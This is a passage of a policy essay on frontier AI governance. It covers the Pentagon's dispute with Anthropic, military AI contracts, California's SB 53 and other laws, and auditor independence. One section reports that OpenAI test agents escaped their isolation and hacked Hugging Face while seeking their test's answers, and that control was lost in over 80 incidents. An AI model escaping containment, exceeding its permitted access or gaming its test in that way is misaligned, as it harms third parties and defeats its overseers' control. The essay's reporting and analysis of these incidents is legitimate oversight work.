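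The department's users could apply Claude to foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not to mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

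In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's AI services contracts.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The court observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

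Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The department had up to six months to phase out Claude, and Anthropic had to keep supplying it in the meantime. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

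The government's other powers made the contract dispute a much larger threat. A customer that dislikes a restriction can normally withdraw only its own business, which here was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could bear that risk, and investors still invested heavily in its share offering in November, but a smaller developer might have removed the restrictions.

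### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The California court provisionally blocked one designation in March, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had punished it without a proper chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

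In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

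Much of this case depended on the meaning of "manipulate", a word in the second statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that it implied hostile intent. The majority read it as neutral about intent and held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

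Henderson also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. If she is right, a supplier can protect itself by accepting only restrictions it cannot enforce, which would be nearly useless as safeguards.

The California ruling remained in effect after September, so the government's broader measures were unlawful, but the designation under the other statute stood. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

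### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

The government appeals to democratic authority, arguing that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the more practical argument that when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a technology the military depends on, commanders cannot be sure the technology will be available when they need it.

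For example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Missile defence should not depend on such a call, and the department was right to object if it understood the offer correctly. But the two sides could solve the problem by agreeing on the exceptions in advance. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

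Amodei replied that Anthropic accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. The company objected to autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had not yet considered it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

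The democratic argument is convincing about what the army may do, but it does not establish that a particular company must sell the army the means to do it. A manufacturer that declines to make a weapon has not overruled the president. The argument is stronger once soldiers depend on a model, which is a good reason to settle restrictions before deployment. The argument is also incomplete, because Congress is elected too. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warned that without new laws, Pentagon contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds. If a contract requires only that uses be lawful, the executive branch in effect sets its own limits wherever no law applies.

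### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes part of the text, which lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". An amendment on 2 March, made after criticism, added that the department must not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

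The weapons clause is weaker than a ban because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text dates one directive on autonomous weapons, but not the "Department policy" it also mentions. The surveillance clauses use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so they may not cover cases where the system collects more information about Americans than the user intended, which was part of Anthropic's concern.

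OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over its filters and monitors, and has staff with security clearance working alongside the government. Anthropic's contract had stricter terms, but the company had no way of knowing whether the department obeyed them. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". That seems too harsh if OpenAI can block a request. But mass surveillance may be hard for a filter to recognise, because a request to match two lists of names looks much the same whatever its purpose.

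OpenAI's agreement also makes the case against Anthropic harder to understand. The department called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, even though nobody disputed that the company could not reach its deployed models. Yet it accepted OpenAI, which could block its requests in the middle of an operation. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI had agreed to the words "all lawful purposes".

Google accepted looser terms in late April. According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, citing The Information, the contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Alex Turner,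 a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the agreement and wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that he had spent two months trying to prevent it.

| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | No intentional surveillance | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight |
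| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight |
| Power over filters | None after delivery | OpenAI decides | Google must help adjust them on request |

On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks (Army Times, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) added Oracle to the list a few hours later. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the agreements showed that he did.

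A large customer can loosen safeguards across an industry by playing suppliers off against one another. OpenAI had asked the department to offer its terms to every developer, which might have set a common minimum, but Google's contract two months later reportedly conceded more to the government. A customer has less bargaining power over a developer whose product nobody else can match, because that developer is harder to replace. By April the government was discussing Anthropic's new hacking model, Mythos, with the company, and according to press reports cited by Lin, the NSA was already deploying it.

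### Suppliers that are also investors

Chip and cloud companies have become some of the largest investors in the developers that buy from them. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That was nearly twice the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, then about $135 billion, though Microsoft will spend much of the revenue on running the data centres.

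An ordinary shareholder profits only if the developer does well. A supplier that owns shares also earns money each time the developer trains or runs a model, and it keeps those payments if an accident later ruins the developer. It therefore has more reason than other shareholders to favour growth and less to fear a disaster, although a stake worth $135 billion is still a great deal to lose.

The arrangement's terms determine whether it makes delay more expensive. Money raised by selling shares has no repayment date, so it can give a developer more time than a loan would. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue also shrink if a late launch reduces sales, at least until they reach the cap. But a firm commitment to buy computing power stays the same when sales fall, so if a developer relies on a new model to pay for that computing power, a delay may threaten its supply of chips as well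 as its sales.

Anthropic's delay shows that a developer with these commitments can still be cautious. But the company had just raised more from investors than it had committed to spend in the coming year, and many of the computers it had paid for presumably stayed busy. A longer pause, or one that began when money was short, would be a harder test. The published summary of OpenAI's agreement mentions no power for Microsoft to order the removal of a safeguard, but a developer that cannot afford to stop may weaken one without an order from its supplier.

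### Terms that could protect a safeguard

Developers could ask for contracts that make caution cheaper. For example, if a safety test failed, a clause could postpone a funding deadline and reduce minimum purchases during repairs. In the $2 billion example, the developer would then lose only the $500 million from launching late, and a one-third chance of punishment would again be enough. Someone independent would have to confirm the failure, because a developer that was behind schedule would be tempted to invoke the clause. Investors would probably charge for accepting it. The published Microsoft and OpenAI terms do not include such a clause.

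A developer could also reserve the right to suspend service without penalty while it investigates a suspected breach. OpenAI says it can terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government violates the terms. But a company may hesitate to terminate a contract over one doubtful incident, and suspending a single user or function would be easier to justify. OpenAI wrote that it did not expect a violation, and it has not announced any use of its right to terminate.

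The clearest evidence of restraint is companies declining work before they sign a contract. Tom's Hardware reports that Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, even as it accepted the broader agreement. Refusing a project is simpler than policing one because the company doesn't need a right to inspect or a way to detect misuse.

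A right to suspend service is useful only if the developer can cut the customer off. Anthropic could not, because its models ran on systems it did not control. OpenAI hosts its models, so it could, but a government customer can retaliate in ways the contract does not provide for. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

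## What does the law require of AI developers, and how is it enforced?

A developer can resist a customer or an investor more easily when the law forbids what they want. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide them. The state laws mostly require a developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them, so they help it resist a demand only if it has already promised in writing to refuse it.

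### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later retraining. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

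Most of the act's duties, and all of the fines for breaking them, apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would still have to report serious incidents, though the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

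A large developer must publish a framework on how it handles ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must then comply with that framework. But the act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. For example, a developer could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by stating that it sometimes consults them.

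The developer can amend the framework whenever it likes. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, so it can apparently release a model under a weaker rule before outsiders have read it. The justification is more than companies had to give the public before SB 53, but no official has to approve it.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith.

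A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

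Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A watchdog group that spots a breach can publish its findings and hope the attorney general acts. Some employees who report dangers have legal protection, but they cannot sue for the fine either.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, such as the Pentagon. If such a contract required a developer to depart from its own framework, California could not fine the developer for complying.

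### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act follows SB 53 closely but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat offenders. The EU's AI Act covers more companies and allows much larger fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
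|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations, developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
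| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups it with the other two state laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European law differs in substance from all three because it directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. A company could follow its own framework perfectly and still break the AI Act if the framework is too weak. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A detailed, voluntary Code of Practice offers companies one way to show compliance.

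These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine model providers until 2 August 2026. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act during 2026, but this date appears to have held. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider, which is unsurprising after four months. The largest penalties available against frontier developers therefore seem not to have been used yet.

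### OpenAI's framework and the missing tiers

OpenAI has given the American approach its hardest test so far. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also summarises how it complies with the European code.

The document sorts models into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model in the lowest loss-of-control tier deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. A model in the second tier can reliably avoid detection, even by a monitor that reads its written reasoning. In the third tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also names harmful manipulation as a fourth danger but has not defined tiers for it.

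In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had not published a tier in any category for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after the framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the later two models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

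For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the complaint is mostly about paperwork. The top two tiers in the new framework closely match the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so readers can infer that it belongs in roughly the third tier. But the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category, as the Midas Project pointed out, so readers could not infer a tier for the danger that OpenAI's own agents had just illustrated.

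The omission may have been illegal, though OpenAI has a defence because it wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers in every category before accepting a risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessment results. If OpenAI did assign a loss-of-control tier, it should probably have published it. If it didn't, it has to explain why assigning one to the models it was about to sell was inappropriate or impracticable.

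However, publishing the tier would not have obliged OpenAI to do anything in particular. The framework does not list different mitigations for each tier, although Forlini and Nolan write that the company committed to them. In the framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and no deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is appropriate and acceptable. The company's legal department oversees changes to the framework, and two boards or their committees receive material changes "for oversight".

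An earlier dispute concerned a more specific promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes, and the Midas Project said the company had not put them in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

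The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute was never settled. Three months later OpenAI designated the new, less specific document as its framework under SB 53. A similar accusation would now be harder to prove because the document commits the company to less detail, though the dispute may not have caused the change, since OpenAI also had European duties to meet.

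### How the law can reward vague promises

Suppose one developer promises to use a particular filter on any model it releases that scores above 20 per cent on a hacking test, while its rival promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then release models that score 25 per cent, without the filter. The first developer has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the second has probably complied. A lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its promises as vague as its rival's.

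A numerical limit makes a breach easier to detect. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Had SB 53 been in force, an attorney general could have started a case by comparing the model's score with the limit.

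A case against Google would have been much harder to prove. Its framework called for new evaluations after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the older model's published evaluations still applied, and later said it had done additional ones. To prove a breach, the state would first have to persuade a court that the improvement was "material". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which has an interest in presenting such cases as violations, but Google's wording would be open to dispute whoever brought the case.

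Anthropic avoided some of this risk by separating its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. OpenAI also has two separate frameworks, and it acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires.

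A company may have legitimate reasons for keeping two documents. Companies might stop making ambitious statements if each one carried a legal penalty, and a voluntary policy can still guide staff. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's general claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely said it was following its voluntary policy might still face a fine. But it could avoid the fine by changing the policy or admitting that it no longer followed it.

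Precise promises can also distort the tests. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a law that enforces companies' own thresholds gives them a reason to keep the thresholds vague and to find that their models fall below any precise ones.

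Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developers write the standards. In American financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board, so companies cannot choose the rules for their own accounts. A similar arrangement for AI would remove developers' incentive to write vague standards, but AI researchers have had much less time to agree on how to measure loss of control than accountants have had to agree on how to measure a company's finances.

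### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests in July 2026, exposing a different gap. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models or applications that its customers use.

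SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack fell below the act's reporting threshold. Under the act's definition of a critical safety incident, theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the harm to the five datasets involved was far below the required 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

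The closest fit is the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but the state would have had to prove that they did so by deceiving OpenAI and that this made a disaster more likely. The category also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, though it presumably had not meant the test to include another company's servers.

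Even if the attack had qualified, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. A developer that monitors its models badly may therefore get more time to report than one that monitors them closely. The AI Act might not have applied either, because it generally exempts research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market.

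SB 53 offered another possible route to enforcement because it required OpenAI to follow its own framework. The framework's security measures include isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections "by default". An attorney general could argue that an environment from which hundreds of agents escaped did not meet that description. OpenAI could answer that it had promised restrictions but had not guaranteed that they would always work.

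### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State officials turned to their general powers. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after a group of states had written to the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In February, he had already said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

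California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate protection. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

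The state also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the safeguards of its public models while training and testing new ones. Tests of dangerous abilities require this, but containment then depends almost entirely on the isolated environment and the people watching it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

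Bonta says OpenAI obstructed the investigation by handing over little more than public material, its own blog posts, and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these claims. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that its models bypassed their isolation, and had announced stricter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

The two statutes on the complaint's cover are California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. The first allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by the company and one by the nonprofit that controls it, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, which could make the total far larger.

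Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits it made from them. An order may do more than a fine to make future tests safer, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors experimental models, and a company that disobeys a court order risks further punishment. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework. The public nuisance claim may be hard to prove, because the state must show interference with rights that many people share, and the best-documented victim is one company.

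### The case for "trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the fullest defence of SB 53's approach six days before the lawsuit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators. If they write detailed rules now, AI may change so quickly that the rules lock in the wrong measures, but people may suffer serious harm while legislators wait to understand the risks.

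SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they do. Government then checks the claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts prepared for Newsom in June 2025, first set out this approach. AEI also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

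The OpenAI disputes give this defence some support. The Midas Project could notice the missing tiers because OpenAI had to publish a framework and a report for each model. Even vague frameworks are useful evidence, because legislators can see which subjects companies refuse to be specific about. The law has also already spread, so New York and Illinois can improve on it.

But SB 53 does far more to make people trust companies than to let anyone verify their claims. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, and the act gives it no right to inspect a laboratory or test a model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, but the final version dropped both. The figure of more than 80 incidents came out because OpenAI gave it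 to investigators, whose inquiry began only after an attack became public.

The Carnegie paper accepts much of this. It calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government learns of serious incidents. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers now works at OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves show how few people understand the subject well enough to write the rules, follow them or check compliance, but they do not discredit the paper's argument.

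### Lobbying in Sacramento and Washington

SB 53 was the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024. Eight of California's representatives in Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening before the veto. SB 1047 could have required developers to report a critical failure of a model's technical controls if the failure made a disaster more likely, so the bill might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed it.

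Industry was divided over the replacement bill. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 listed Anthropic among the supporters and two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. Three others, including CCIA, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Some of these positions may have predated the latest amendments, according to the analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them.

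Companies can also try to get Congress to override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Their argument is reasonable, since frontier models are sold everywhere and complying with many different state laws is expensive. But overriding those laws without replacing them would leave developers with no such duties. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing a similar attempt through the Federal Communications Commission (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to override state laws. According to Gallagher, its proposal included no federal duty to publish a safety framework or have anyone check it.

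In June, OpenAI proposed a middle course, a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would turn the main state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*. This would be much better than overriding state laws without replacing them, but its value would depend on whether states could still go further. If they could not, Congress would have to fix any gap in SB 53, such as the one OpenAI's own agents found six weeks after the proposal.

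In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major developer to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

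That definition would have covered what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents reached customers' datasets, and it does not require anyone to die or lose $1 billion. But it is still narrow. It might not cover agents that shut down a hospital's computers without reading its files, and it would not cover agents that took over only the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did in another part of the same incident.

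OpenAI also had commercial reasons to propose a legal duty. It was about to tighten its own monitoring, and the duty would impose similar costs on its rivals, including Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar escapes. A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of being careful, so OpenAI's commercial interest is no reason to reject the proposal. But a company that helps write such a rule after an accident has an interest in making it cover little beyond that accident.

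### What three federal bills would let government block

All the American laws described so far let a developer release a model first and argue about compliance afterwards. Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

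Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model it found dangerous but would not set binding federal safety standards. Officials would have to justify each decision without a fixed rule, against the objections of a developer with a great deal of money at stake. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that answered questions with redacted messages and old blog posts would then delay its own product, so it would have a strong reason to hand over the evidence. But a slow or understaffed regulator would also delay safe models.

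The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would let the government block dangerous models and limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders.

The difference matters for a case like Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models that attacked it. A regulator with the power to refuse a release would have acted too late, unless it could also intervene during testing. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have understood the unauthorised traffic sooner than the company did. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

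## Can auditors be independent of the companies they check?

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Until it or a similar law passes, outsiders can inspect a developer only by invitation, and the developer largely decides what they see. Older industries also rely on private auditors, and their record shows how an audit can fail even when the auditor is competent.

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and can replace it. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. If an honest report would end the contract, the auditor would lose $50 million in fees by writing one. A lenient report might have a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure might cost the auditor $200 million in other business, so the expected loss from leniency is $10 million. The auditor, whose work is supposed to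 make the developer more likely to get caught, may therefore have little fear of getting caught itself.

An auditor can favor a client without lying, by running fewer tests or reading an ambiguous result kindly, and it may sincerely believe it is being fair. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a study of a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The researchers knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

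### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

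But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

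The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
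3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted little attention. The new system made such false reports 80 per cent less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points.

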